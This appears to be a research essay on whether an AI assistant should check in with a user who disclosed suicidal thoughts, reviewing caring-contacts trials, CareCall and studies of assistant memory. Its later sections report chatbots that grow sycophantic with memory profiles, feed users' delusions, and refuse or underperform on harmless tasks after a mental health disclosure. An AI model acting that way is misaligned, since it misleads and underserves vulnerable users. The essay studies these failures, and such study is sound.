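Self-reports are good evidence on some questions that matter for designing a check-in, though they don't show whether it prevents suicide. They show that many suicidal people welcome a call from a counsellor, including those at highest risk, who reported the most benefit. They also suggest what to talk about, since callers rated the follow-up more highly when counsellors had discussed places to go for distraction, people to ring, safe use of alcohol and drugs, and the caller's reasons for dying.

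There isn't much better evidence elsewhere in crisis-line research. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* covers 33 studies, only two of which were randomised trials. The stronger trial tested a training course for counsellors, not follow-up.

### Why a message might help

Motto's explanation was that suicidal people feel cut off, and that regular contact from someone who cares eases that feeling. He thought this would work only if the other person got in touch first and asked for nothing. About a quarter of the people who got his letters wrote back appreciatively. One called the writer "the most persistent son of a bitch I've ever encountered" and took the persistence as proof that the interest was sincere.

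*Piloting an ecological momentary assessment block design to examine suicide outcomes* (Law, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) breaks this explanation into parts. A message that suicidal people didn't have to ask for may weaken their belief that they are a burden or make them feel that they matter to somebody. It may also remind them of support outside the situation they feel trapped in, or of people they have responsibilities to.

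To see whether these feelings could be tracked, Law and colleagues sent caring texts to 30 psychiatric outpatients and veterans for three months. For one week each month, they also asked participants to answer short surveys three times a day. Participants wanted to die more when they felt like more of a burden, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.57. The link was weaker when they felt trapped (0.26), and there was no clear link between wanting to die and feeling that they mattered.

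This shows that some of these feelings rise and fall with suicidal thoughts, but because everybody got the texts, we can't tell whether the texts changed those feelings. The desire to live rose between the first survey and the last, but the desire to die and suicidal urges did not clearly fall, and only 17 people had data for that comparison.

*Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention* (Wright, Evanson and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial, now under way, in which 510 US veterans and service members under stress get 13 caring texts over a year, surveys, or both. Unlike nearly all earlier trials, this one doesn't select people for being suicidal. The researchers expect to publish results in winter 2027.

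Some evidence suggests that connection alone is not enough to prevent suicide. Motto and Bostrom describe an earlier study in which volunteers kept up a relationship with 200 patients for two years. The patients' depression and personal relationships improved, but their suicide rate was no lower than the comparison group's.

The other main explanation is that a message gives people a route back to care. Some of Motto's patients, or their families, turned to the letter writer in a new crisis because they were embarrassed about having refused treatment or didn't know where else to start. Some of the veterans told interviewers that they had used the resource card to find mental health care. This explanation also fits ACTION-J, where much of the work was finding and arranging care. But Homan and colleagues found no reliable evidence across six trials that brief interventions get more people into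 care.

If contact helps because people know that somebody took the trouble to write, a message that took nobody any trouble may help much less (the next section covers machine senders). If it helps by giving people a route back to care, the sender matters less, but somebody has to be available to respond. In the pilot by Law and colleagues, staff answered replies during working hours, and the veterans' organisation could connect a person in distress directly to 988.

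### When contact feels intrusive

Few people ask for the messages to stop. In San Francisco, 11 of the 389 did, or about 3%. Among the veterans, only 70 opted out, although the crisis line had enrolled them without asking. These numbers are reassuring, but they don't count people who dislike the letters and throw them away.

*Patient perspectives on an intervention after suicide attempt* (Michaud, Dorogi and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 41 people whom a hospital in Lausanne, Switzerland, had treated after an attempt. Thirteen had taken part in a programme that included calls from a nurse over three months. The other 28 gave their views after hearing a description of it.

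Many liked the idea of the calls, and one person said it felt like having a friend ring to check in. Others complained that calls were intrusive when too frequent, that some felt impersonal, or that nobody had agreed a schedule with them. One person already had a doctor who rang regularly, and found the extra calls oppressive. Another was ashamed of the attempt and wanted to forget it. Some people thought three months was too short.

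No single schedule would suit all of these people, and one of them suggested agreeing with each person on how often to call and when. An assistant could ask Ana about her preferences on Tuesday night. It could also ask whether anyone else is already checking on her, since a person with an attentive therapist may need another check-in less than someone who has nobody.

Being asked about suicidal thoughts can be unpleasant. Some participants in the pilot by Law and colleagues said that answering three surveys a day made their low mood worse when they were already distressed. Any sensible check-in would be far less frequent, but an assistant that asked Ana about suicide every time she opened the app could have a similar effect.

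### How far this applies to Ana

Nearly all the trials enrolled people who had been in hospital or had attempted suicide. We don't know whether Ana has ever attempted suicide. If her risk is lower than theirs, an equally effective message would prevent fewer attempts per thousand people like her, and it would reach more people who didn't need it.

Ana would also hear from the assistant sooner, within three days. Motto's first letter arrived more than a month after discharge, and the veterans' first card came a month after their call. Earlier contact might be better, because the advantage in ACTION-J appeared within the first three months, when case managers were already in touch with people. But among the light messages described here, only the Toronto emails started nearly as early, and they made no clear difference.

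Perhaps the most important difference is that people who receive a caring contact don't have to respond. If the assistant asks Ana on Friday how she has been since Tuesday, she has to answer, change the subject or ignore the question. So follow-up on return is more like a crisis line's phone call than Motto's letters, and the evidence for those calls is mostly what callers say about them. Outreach could copy the letters more closely, with a message saying only that the assistant hopes she is doing all right and that she needn't reply.

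An AI company could find out which works better, because it reaches far more people at risk than any of these trials did. With users' consent, it could randomise what they receive and get a clear answer on suicidal thoughts within months. Attempts and deaths would be harder to measure, since the company rarely learns what happens to people after they close the app. Motto's team checked coroners' files and death certificates; the company would need participants' permission to check their health and death records.

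## Can a machine be the one who checks in?

Jerome Motto's team typed every letter individually, but health services now often send caring contacts as form letters, and sometimes a computer sends them. If form letters still help, it is hard to see why a person has to send them. But if the letters help because somebody took the trouble to send them, an assistant's message may help much less.

### Form letters and the name at the bottom

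Nationwide Children's Hospital in Columbus, Ohio, sends automated texts to teenagers after a suicidal crisis. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents* (Thomas, Camacho and colleagues, 2024) describes the program. Hospital staff wrote two sets of eight supportive messages with hopeful pictures, with advice from a survivor of a suicide attempt and from patients. At first, a web application sent one set over four months, starting the day after discharge. The other set was for teenagers who were admitted again. In September 2021, the hospital switched to 19 texts over a year. Anyone who texts back gets an automatic reply with links to crisis services.

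Of the 1,888 teenagers who enrolled in the shorter version, 95% completed it, though completing it took no effort. Among the 264 who answered a survey at the end, 88% felt at least moderately supported and 86% would have liked more texts. But only about one in seven answered, and those who found the texts hollow had little reason to respond. The results show that many teenagers like automated messages, but without a control group they don't show that the messages prevent anything.

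Patients in Toronto wanted something more personal. *Implementation of caring contacts using patient feedback to reduce suicide‐related outcomes* (Steinberg, Amini and colleagues, 2024) describes focus groups with 15 people, most of whom had been in a psychiatric hospital or a suicidal crisis. Participants wanted to hear from staff they had connected with, "not random people", as one put it. One suggested the message could say "I hope your pet is doing well". Some found it impersonal to be sent crisis numbers repeatedly.

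An assistant would meet only some of these wishes. It has never looked after Ana as a nurse would, but it has a record of what she typed on Tuesday. Unlike the Ohio texts, its message could therefore be specific to her.

The Ohio texts also differ from an assistant's messages because people chose the words and software only delivers them. A teenager who gets one can correctly think that somebody at the hospital wanted her to have it, even if nobody was thinking about her that day. If a language model writes to Ana in its own name, the words may fit her situation much better, but perhaps no person knows she was in trouble.

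A model could also write in a person's name. Campaign Asia's *AI answers family calls for dementia patients in South Korea* describes A.I.ways Call, an app that mimics relatives' voices to comfort people with dementia. A message to Ana signed by a support worker who had never seen it would be a similar deception. It might comfort her more than an honest message would, but if she found out, she could reasonably conclude that the concern was fake. The company could instead honestly tell her that its staff wrote a short message for people who have had a very bad night and that software sends it.

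The study of caring letters to US veterans can't show how much it matters that the sender is human, because both signers, a clinician and a fellow veteran, were people.

### Who CareCall rings, and who listens

CareCall, a service from the South Korean internet company Naver, is the closest existing case to an AI that checks on people. *CareCall* (2020) describes an early version that rang people in quarantine twice a day and asked yes-or-no questions about COVID-19 symptoms. The later version uses a language model to hold open-ended conversations.

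In November 2021, a district of Busan began using CareCall to ring people who lived alone, and by October 2022 it was calling about 6,000 people across the country. South Korea had recently passed a law on preventing "lonely deaths", in which somebody dies alone. Most of the people CareCall rang were poor and middle-aged or older. Local officials who already provided them with social care had suggested the service to them.

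*Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that phones people once or twice a week. A female voice chats with them for two or three minutes about daily life, mainly meals, sleep, general health, going out and exercise. Software then marks each topic as positive, negative or unknown, and flags possible emergencies such as chest pain or difficulty breathing. Staff can see the results and listen to the recording on a dashboard.

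In a pilot that the city of Seoul ran with 301 people, a machine made the routine calls and 14 part-time workers followed up on most of the problems it found. If a recording suggested that someone was skipping meals or sleeping badly, a worker rang to check and reported anything noteworthy to the officials responsible for that person's care. Staff also contacted people who missed several calls in a row.

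Jo and colleagues observed focus groups with 14 users and interviewed five users, five of the workers and ten developers. Many users liked the calls. One, who had lost a job the year before and had barely anyone to talk to, was glad to be asked about health. The workers noticed that some people looked forward to the scheduled calls. They said they couldn't have made so many calls themselves, and that the recordings helped them see whom to worry about.

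Some users preferred check-ins from a machine because they didn't have to worry about burdening a person or turning one down. One felt sorry for a health officer who had to ring at the weekend, but didn't have to feel that way about an AI. Another found it hard to say no to friends who rang to suggest dinner, because depression sometimes made going out too much. In their survey, Varadarajan and colleagues found that not wanting to burden anyone is the most common reason people give for taking their distress to an AI.

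But the strongest reactions in the study were to human calls. One worker said a few people cried when she called and told her they wouldn't otherwise have spoken a word that day. Users also still got their existing calls from officials alongside CareCall, so the study can't show that a machine would be enough for someone who hears from nobody else.

The chatbot made mistakes that would be serious with someone like Ana. It once told a user, "Hope you stay healthy not to burden your family". Suicidal people often believe they are a burden, so a remark like that could do harm. During development, it also invited people to go hiking or to karaoke. The model behind it dates from 2021, and the main assistants of late 2026 are much less likely to make such mistakes. But a company that messages a million people at risk has to worry about rare mistakes too.

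Users also expected more than the service could give. They asked for lunch deliveries, fridge repairs and someone to go with them to the doctor. In some places the officials reading the logs could arrange food, but the part-time workers in Seoul could only pass requests on. Many users wanted CareCall to ring the emergency services by itself. The developers refused to offer this because they didn't trust the software to catch every emergency. When a friendly voice asks people how they are, they will mention needs like these, and somebody has to be able to meet them.

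Two of the four researchers worked for Naver, and the lead researcher did the work as an intern there. The users in the study had answered nearly all their calls, and the pilot was only two months old, so the study leaves out people who disliked the calls and stopped answering.

### When CareCall began to remember

At the time of those interviews, CareCall had no memory of earlier calls. It kept asking one person with severe back pain whether they had been out for a walk. One user complained that after many weeks it still felt like "talking to a stranger".

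Naver added memory to its chatbot in September 2022. After each call, a model now writes a few sentences about the person's health, meals, sleep, pets and the places they visit, and updates them when something changes. On a later call, the chatbot might ask whether a sore leg is any better.

Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, compared 66 people who had the version with memory and 81 who had the version without. They counted what came up in 1,252 calls over each person's first ten weeks:

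| What people expressed | Times per 100 calls, with memory | Times per 100 calls, without |
|---|---|---|
| Details about a health problem | 59 | 27 |
| Details about medical treatment | 32 | 13 |
| Details about meals | 18 | 4 |
| Details about physical activity | 12 | 22 |
| Appreciation of the chatbot | 88 | 50 |

People whose chatbot had memory disclosed far more about their health. They gave less detail about exercise, perhaps because CareCall ends a call after 15 exchanges and talking about health had used them up.

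The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of memory. Jo and colleagues did not randomise participants, since the two groups lived in different municipalities. They also dropped 27 people from the memory group because the chatbot had never referred back to anything those people had said, and they applied no such filter to the other group. The chatbot can only refer back to what a person has already disclosed, so the filter probably left the memory group more talkative on average.

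Changes within the memory group are more persuasive. Each time the chatbot referred back to an earlier call, people then disclosed about 8% more detail. They may have disclosed more because they were getting used to the calls, although the number of earlier calls made little difference to most of what the researchers counted. One man complained on his fourth call that he was talking to an answering machine. On the sixth, the chatbot asked about his back pain, and by the ninth he was telling it that he took psychiatric medication.

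This evidence suggests that people can take a specific question from a machine about last week as interest rather than surveillance. It doesn't cover suicidal thoughts, which are much harder to disclose than a bad leg.

Some people disliked being reminded of a condition that was never going to improve. When the chatbot kept asking about it, they became frustrated or gave the same short answer every week. Some also had privacy concerns about sensitive health topics. If Ana has had suicidal thoughts for years, she too might have to report each time that nothing has changed.

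CareCall is still running. In *네이버, 의료 AI 이어 시니어 케어까지···헬스케어 사업판 키운다*, 유 (2026) reported in November that Naver had separated the service's business structure and was extending its partnerships into dementia prevention. So its future seems to be more in care for older people than in mental health crises.

### Other machines that get in touch

Other Korean services divide the work differently. *충주시, 9월부터 AI로 24시간 어르신 돌봄 서비스* (소, 2026) describes one that the city of Chungju planned to start in September 2026, which detects when an older person's phone has gone unused for a long time. The software first sends a message asking if the person is all right. If necessary, a phone call follows, and in a crisis a control centre sends help. Treating a lack of use as a warning sign is reasonable for a phone that somebody uses every day. It would be a poor rule for an assistant, because if Ana doesn't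 open the app for three days, she may just not have needed it.

*NH농협생명 '안심돌봄 콜' 운영* (이, 2026) reports that the insurer NH Nonghyup Life is piloting a service in which a nurse calls older people and AI analyses their speech for signs of cognitive decline. This keeps a human caller but doesn't save much of the nurse's time, and crisis centres are already short of people to make calls.

In the United States, Hippocratic AI sells software that phones patients for hospitals and insurers. The company's own paper about its product, *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), reports more than 10 million real patient calls, an average patient rating of 8.95 and a clinical safety score of 99.9%.

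The company's most useful numbers are about handing a patient over to a human. Its main model made errors in 7.4% of the cases it checked, but the rate fell to 0.07% when more than 30 other models supervised the conversation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had an error rate of 15%, but it is too old to be a useful comparison. If the company's numbers are right, the model that talks to Ana should not be the only one deciding whether she needs a person. The numbers don't show whether patients felt cared for.

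Another weakness is that an AI assistant can skip required parts of a conversation. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 80 older adults a voice assistant for three days. The assistant, ARC, was built on GPT-4o and followed a plan for each session. People liked it and said they would use it, but when it departed from the plan, it mostly left out required parts rather than wandering off the subject. Similarly, CareCall's developers couldn't promise local officials that the chatbot would ask a particular question. In a check-in after a suicidal crisis, the omitted question could be whether the person is still thinking about suicide. A company can guard against this by having ordinary software insert that question, in wording that people have approved.

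Therapy chatbots have also sent prompts for years. Woebot, which taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, messaged its users every day or two. In a 2017 trial run by its developers, 70 students got either Woebot or an e-book about depression for two weeks, and depression fell more in the Woebot group. The company closed the app in June 2025. That year, researchers at Dartmouth College reported a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built on generative AI, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more among those who used Therabot than among those on a waiting list.

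These trials suggest that software can help people who agree to use it. But the prompts were part of a whole course of help, so the trials can't show what a prompt does by itself. A message that only asks Ana how she is would leave out most of the help those users got.

### Whether care needs somebody who cares

Some people think that a caring message works entirely through its effect on the reader. Readers cry over characters in novels even though they know the characters never existed. Similarly, a Friday message reminding Ana of the plan she made for bad nights can work whoever sent it. CareCall's users knew they were talking to software. One told Jo and colleagues, "I know it's just an AI, but I'm comforted by being checked in". Another, aged 81, said that it felt "more caring than human beings", because even family can't remember everything.

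Others think the message has value because somebody took the trouble to send it. A letter from a busy person is evidence that you matter to somebody. The San Francisco patient who took Motto's persistence as proof of sincerity reasoned this way. Software can persist with a million people at once, so its persistence is not proof of sincerity. One CareCall user, who described himself as lonely and without connections, said the questions meant a lot to him, then added, "I would have thanked them if it were a human, but it's not".

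This second view can be read as a prediction that a message helps less when people know a machine sent it. If form letters clearly worked, they would count against this prediction by showing that a message can help without much personal attention. But the evidence for short messages is mixed. Motto's letters, which came from someone the patient had met, had better results than the veterans' cards, which came from strangers. This fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence because the two studies differed in many other ways.

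The view can also be a claim about what is good for people, apart from how they feel. Suppose Ana is equally comforted by a message from her sister and by one from an assistant. In the first case she also has a sister who is thinking about her, and that seems good for her apart from the comfort. But it doesn't follow that the assistant should stay silent. If no person is going to write to Ana on Friday, a message from the assistant doesn't deprive her of anything.

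The main danger is that a check-in from software will replace one from a person. Jo and colleagues warn that relatives may visit less often if they know software is checking on someone, and a city could use CareCall to justify cutting calls from its officials. Ana's sister doesn't know about Tuesday, so a check-in by the assistant can't give her an excuse to stay away, but it could make Ana less likely to tell her. The assistant could reduce that risk by asking Ana whether she has talked to anyone since Tuesday.

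A trial could test the prediction fairly directly. Researchers could randomly assign people who consent to follow-up to get no message, a message from an assistant in its own name, or the same words from a staff member who had actually read about their situation. None of the studies described here randomly assigned people at risk of suicide to hear from an AI. Their evidence about machine senders comes mostly from lonely older people with ordinary health problems, and we don't know how well it applies to people who want to die.

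In the meantime, the assistant shouldn't pretend to have feelings to get the benefit of them. CareCall told one user, "Your health is very important to me". If an assistant tells Ana that it has been worrying about her since Tuesday, it is making a claim that the company has no good reason to believe. It could instead say that she mentioned thinking of ending her life and ask how things are now, which is accurate and still kind.

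The response to Ana's answer may matter more than whether a person or a machine asked the question. When a CareCall user said something alarming, a person could listen to the recording and call back. If Ana replies that things are worse, an assistant with no person to alert can only keep talking and give her the helpline number again.

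## Does memory make an assistant's help better or worse?

An assistant that remembers Tuesday's conversation with Ana can ask her about it on Friday, but that memory can also affect its help with her cover letter. The evidence so far suggests that remembering a crisis does little by itself to make an assistant follow up, and that remembering a user's profile often makes other answers worse. Most of this evidence comes from simulations, and none of it compares real people at risk whose assistant had memory with similar people whose assistant had none.

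### A crisis halfway through sixty conversations

The most direct study is by Min and colleagues, from November 2026. They used chat histories donated by 22 people, each covering at least six months, to build simulated users with the same jobs, families and worries as the donors. They made 72 versions of each simulated user, varying how the person wrote and how much they knew about health, and ran each version through nine simulations, for a total of 14,256.

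A simulation ran for 60 conversations. In two of its three conditions, the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an anxiety crisis halfway through. The user never mentioned the crisis again in one of these conditions, and came back to it one to three times in the other. The third condition was a control with no crisis. The assistant had memory in all three.

To judge whether advice came at the right time, the researchers worked with three mental health professionals to define four states of recovery:

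| State | What the user's messages show | Advice that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Acute | Needs help right now | Getting through the moment |
| Settling | Immediate danger has passed, but still hurting | Getting through the moment |
| Open | Reflects on the crisis, wants next steps | Setting up support, such as booking counselling |
| Rebuilding | Is getting help and returning to a routine | Setting up support or sticking with longer-term change |

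A user moves up one state after two messages that show progress, and a new crisis sends the user back to the start. Changing the subject doesn't count as progress. By this rule, Ana's request for help with a job application doesn't show whether she is better.

Advice is premature if the user isn't ready for it. For example, it would be premature to tell Ana to commit to a course of therapy while she is still struggling to get through the night, unless she had asked about therapy. Advice lags if the user is ready for more than the assistant offers, as when Ana wants to find a counsellor and the assistant suggests another breathing exercise. A conversation has an omission if it lacks something the clinicians considered critical to the user's safety, such as a source of professional help.

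### What happened when users came back to the crisis

The assistant did better when users reopened the subject themselves:

| Measure | User never mentioned the crisis again | User came back to it |
|---|---|---|
| Premature advice, all crises | 20.8% | 14.9% |
| Lagging advice after suicidal ideation | 25.9% | 20.5% |
| Conversations with an omission, suicidal ideation | 59.3% | 30.8% |
| Conversations with an omission, self-harm | 61.4% | 38.3% |
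| Conversations with an omission, anxiety | 82.7% | 66.8% |

The fall in omissions was statistically significant, unlike the fall in lagging advice, but conversations with omissions remained common. The most common omissions were failures to follow up with the user or to plan next steps. The clinicians found something unproductive in only 1.8% of conversations, and at least one thing they recommended in 69%. A safety test that checks only for harmful replies would miss most of the problems in these conversations.

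Some of the improvement probably comes from the scripts. In half of the return conversations, the user reflected on the crisis, asked for a next step and committed to it. The scoring never counts requested advice as premature, and an assistant is less likely to leave out next steps when the user has just asked for one.

People whose recovery is less clear may get worse help. When simulated users showed strong distress and then withdrew, 18.4% of the advice they got was premature, compared with 10.1% for users who were clearly recovering. If Ana mentions on Friday what happened on Tuesday and then goes quiet, this assistant would be more likely to push her towards plans she isn't ready for. The rate was only 3.4% for users who claimed to be fine while showing signs of distress, but a score for timing doesn't show whether the assistant noticed their distress.

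Min and colleagues found that the assistant gave premature advice about three times as often in the crisis conversations as in calm stretches of the same simulations (7.4% against 2.3%), so mistimed advice wasn't just its usual habit.

The study can't show whether memory made the help better, because every assistant in it had memory. It does show that an assistant can have a record of a crisis and still not follow up. A small side test suggests that remembered facts may not affect advice much. In 30 conversations with one simulated person, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.4-mini made 56 recommendations. Two followed from what it had stored, two contradicted it, and the other 52 did neither.

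The study has other limitations. The simulated users ran on a small open model (Qwen 3-8B), and the assistant was a mid-sized one (Gemma 4-31B), well behind the main assistants of late 2026. A language model scored the replies, and human annotators agreed with it about 70% of the time on what kind of advice a reply contained. Reviewers did find the simulated messages as faithful to the personas as the donors' real messages. But 22 people, mostly under 35, can't represent everyone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

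"Follow-up" in this study also happens only when the user is already in a conversation. Nobody got a message while away from the app, so the results are relevant to Ana's return but not to outreach. Min and colleagues don't conclude that assistants should intervene more by default. They leave open whether a check-in would reduce the risk of relapse or act as an unwanted reminder.

As earlier sections described, OpenAI's safety summaries made ChatGPT's replies safer in the company's own tests, and older people told CareCall more about their health when it remembered earlier calls. These results are more favourable to memory, but neither shows that it improves help after a suicidal crisis, and the evidence that memory can do harm is more direct.

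### Answers that change because of who is asking

In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models questions from a standard test of emotional understanding. The models answered them with no user profile, with the profile of a wealthy, well-connected user, and with that of a user facing hardship. The researchers had removed any question whose answer might reasonably depend on the user's background. For example, if Kevin gets an unexpected promotion, he most likely feels joy, whether the person asking is rich or poor.

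Scores changed significantly for most models, usually for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 91% correct without a profile to 80% with an advantaged one and 77% with a disadvantaged one. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 85% to 82% and 77%. In their written reasoning, the models gave too much weight to the profile. These models are now old, and retraining two small ones on only 500 examples narrowed the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users. Developers can therefore probably reduce the problem if they look for it.

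Mentioning a mental health condition can also make an assistant worse at practical work. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested models on harmless multi-step tasks. The requests had either no introduction, a few sentences about the user's job and hobbies, or those sentences plus "I have a mental health condition." Claude Opus 4.5's average score was 59.5% with no introduction, 50.7% with the ordinary one and 44.6% with the disclosure. GPT-5.2's scores were 62.3%, 55.7% and 51.9%. Refusals also rose.

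More than half of each drop came from the sentences about work and hobbies, so stigma doesn't explain all of it. The disclosure had a modest extra effect, which didn't hold up reliably across models once Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons. GPT-5 mini hardly changed. But the study's design is close to Ana's situation on Friday, when a sentence about her mental health could appear above an unrelated request and she might get a weaker cover letter as a result.

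*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models stored facts about a user, then asked a question about another part of the user's life. The median model let an irrelevant memory distort its answer in 53% of cases, compared with 4% for GPT-5.2 and 18% for Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than users would see in ordinary chats, because the researchers searched for cases that would make models fail and counted a failure if any one of three attempts went wrong. The differences between models are more informative, because they show that the problem is avoidable.

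Part of the difficulty is that models are poor at ignoring the memories the software gives them. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to retrieved memories than to the user's question, even after adjusting for length. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) found that mainstream models were far less accurate than people at deciding whether a remembered preference applied to a new request.

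### Agreement, hopelessness and delusions

Memory can also make an assistant agree with the user too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured this using real histories from 38 US college students, who used a chatbot for two weeks and averaged 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts by people who, according to other Reddit users, had behaved badly. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

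The models answered with no context, with a student's chat history, or with a memory profile condensed from that history:

| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
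| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile increased sycophancy much more than the full history did. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information. If so, a dated safety note without that instruction may do less harm than a general profile. GPT-5.1 did not become more sycophantic in this test with either kind of context.

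Agreement is most dangerous when someone believes something terrible about themselves. Suppose Ana says on Tuesday that nobody would miss her, the assistant remembers it, and on Friday she writes that no employer would want her. A sycophantic assistant might treat the two remarks as a consistent picture of her life, whereas a friend would question both. None of the experiments tested this exact situation, but in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, stored beliefs made models agree too readily in a median of about 97% of cases chosen to provoke such agreement. Even GPT-5.2 did so in 59%.

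There is more research on delusions. *DelusionEval* (2026) prompted current chatbots with real users' past conversations and examined how the chatbots continued them. They still behaved in ways typical of "delusional spirals", in which a chatbot feeds a person's false beliefs rather than helping the person check them. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that chatbots amplified delusions in a similar way in 3,500 simulated conversations of 34 turns each. It measured this by the users' language, not by clinical diagnosis.

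*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked 810 conversations turn by turn between nine chatbots and simulated users with conditions such as depression, mania and psychosis. The simulated users tried to provoke unsafe replies. The chatbots' concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis and more gradually with depression. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok models.

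These three studies look at what builds up within a conversation or a supplied history, so they don't test commercial memory features. But they suggest that carrying everything forward has a drawback. If a chatbot has spent an evening agreeing that a user's neighbours are spying on them, a new chat without memory starts without that agreement, whereas a chatbot with memory may treat the belief as an established fact about the user's life.

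### One bad night as a permanent label

A note can also be unfair to someone even if nothing in it is false. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways memory can mislead a model, and two of them fit Ana's case. The assistant may treat an old impression almost as a diagnosis, so that its records still describe her as "suicidal" long after she has recovered. Or, if it concluded last month that she was only tired, it may play down new symptoms.

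The note may also be wrong. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found that an assistant's summaries of its conversations could retain details that the assistant had introduced and the user had not corrected, even though the model writing the summaries had instructions to record only what the user said. If the assistant guesses on Tuesday that a breakup caused Ana's distress and she doesn't correct it, her file could include the breakup by Friday.

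A company can try to filter out memories that don't matter to the current request, but Pulipaka and colleagues found that the filter soon removes useful memories too. Their strictest setting stopped irrelevant memories from distorting answers, but the models failed to properly use a relevant memory in 97% of the cases that needed one, up from 20%. Having another language model choose the memories cut leakage from 50% to 31%, but raised failures to use relevant memories from 19% to 27% and left sycophancy nearly unchanged.

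A filter that keeps irrelevant memories out of Ana's cover letter would also remove the note about Tuesday, and with it the reason to check on her. The company could avoid this by withholding the note from the model that writes the letter and having other software use it to decide whether to add a sentence asking how she is.

### When to bring up what the assistant remembers

An assistant can bring up even an accurate, recent memory at a bad moment. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, October 2026) interviewed 14 users of AI characters and companions, eight of them specifically about memory. Two days after a low mood, one user was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked "are you okay?" Another kept trying to leave a painful subject, but the companion kept returning to it. A third had deliberately started a new conversation and didn't want an old personal problem brought into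 it. That user thought a week was long enough to remember a passing mood.

But the interviewees also disliked being forgotten. Some took an apt reminder as a sign of care, and one praised a companion for asking whether a batch of jasmine had dried yet. They preferred that a companion pick up an earlier topic naturally, as this one did, rather than announce that it remembered something.

From the interviews, the researchers wrote a set of instructions called Reconsider. Before using a memory, the model has to check five things:

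1. Is it still true, and is it about the right person?
2. Has the user allowed this use of it?
3. Would the reply be worse without it?
4. Is there a reason to use it now?
5. Does it support the conclusion? ("One bad night does not define a personality.")

The model can then ignore the memory, let it shape the reply without mentioning it, mention it openly, or ask first. Asking first means asking a question that the user can easily decline and that doesn't reveal what the memory is about.

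Guo and colleagues tested the Reconsider instructions on 80 invented situations with five models, using two other language models rather than human users as judges. The judges compared each reply with one written under brief, ordinary instructions and preferred the Reconsider reply more often, by margins of 15 and 23 percentage points, with many ties. The advantage was clearest for DeepSeek and Gemini and uncertain for GPT and Claude. In a follow-up test on two models, the researchers removed only the rules about memory and kept the general advice on conversation. The full instructions beat this version by only 6 to 8 points, so much of the original gain may have come from the general advice.

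The examples are more useful than the scores. When a user wanted to celebrate finishing an exam, a model without the full instructions suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the worries about failing, which reminded the user of the stress they wanted to move past. In another case, Reconsider made a model too careful. A user mentioned losing sleep over "that thing", and the model refused to guess what it was, although the user had previously described two likely causes. Both judges preferred the reply that named the two causes.

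### Three ways to open on Friday

Suppose Ana opens a new chat on Friday and writes only that she needs help with a job application. The assistant could begin in any of these ways:

| Opening | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Silence | "Happy to help. Could you paste the advert and tell me about the work you do now?" |
| Direct question | "Before we start, you told me on Tuesday that you were thinking of ending your life. Are you having those thoughts now?" |
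| Light offer | "Happy to help. Could you paste the advert? And if you'd like to talk about how things have been since Tuesday, we can do that too, now or later." |

Saying nothing about Tuesday respects Ana's choice of subject. A model that followed the Reconsider instructions strictly would probably also say nothing, because remembering Tuesday doesn't improve a cover letter. But failing to follow up was one of the most common omissions in the study by Min and colleagues, whose clinicians counted an omission only if it could leave the user at risk. The memory may also affect a reply that doesn't mention it. If Tuesday's summary is still in the model's context, Ana could get a worse letter and no concern for her safety.

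The direct question is the clearest, and crisis-line counsellors ask plainly about suicidal thoughts when they ring back. It isn't premature in Min and colleagues' sense, because they don't count a question as advice. But Ana may be sharing her screen, or feeling well for the first time in days, like the karaoke singer. If the stored note is wrong, the assistant will also have wrongly told her that she was suicidal. This opening makes most sense if she agreed on Tuesday to be asked, or if Friday's message contains a new warning sign, such as wanting to get her affairs in order.

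The light offer comes closest to asking first. Someone reading over her shoulder would learn only that something happened on Tuesday, and she gets help with the application whether or not she takes up the offer. But the offer is easy to decline. A person who believes she is a burden may well ignore it, and then the assistant knows no more about her safety than if it had said nothing. Still, she knows that she can return to the subject. If she does take up the offer, the assistant should ask her directly whether she is still thinking of ending her life.

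The light offer seems the best default unless there is an agreement from Tuesday or a new warning sign. This judgement is based on indirect evidence, because none of these studies tested the three openings with people who had disclosed suicidal thoughts.

Once the assistant has asked or offered, it shouldn't do so again when Ana returns on Saturday to fix a paragraph. One person Guo and colleagues interviewed had given a character a green agate watch, and the AI mentioned it so often that the detail lost its charm. People would tire much faster of being asked about the worst night of their week.

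## Do check-ins make people dependent on the assistant?

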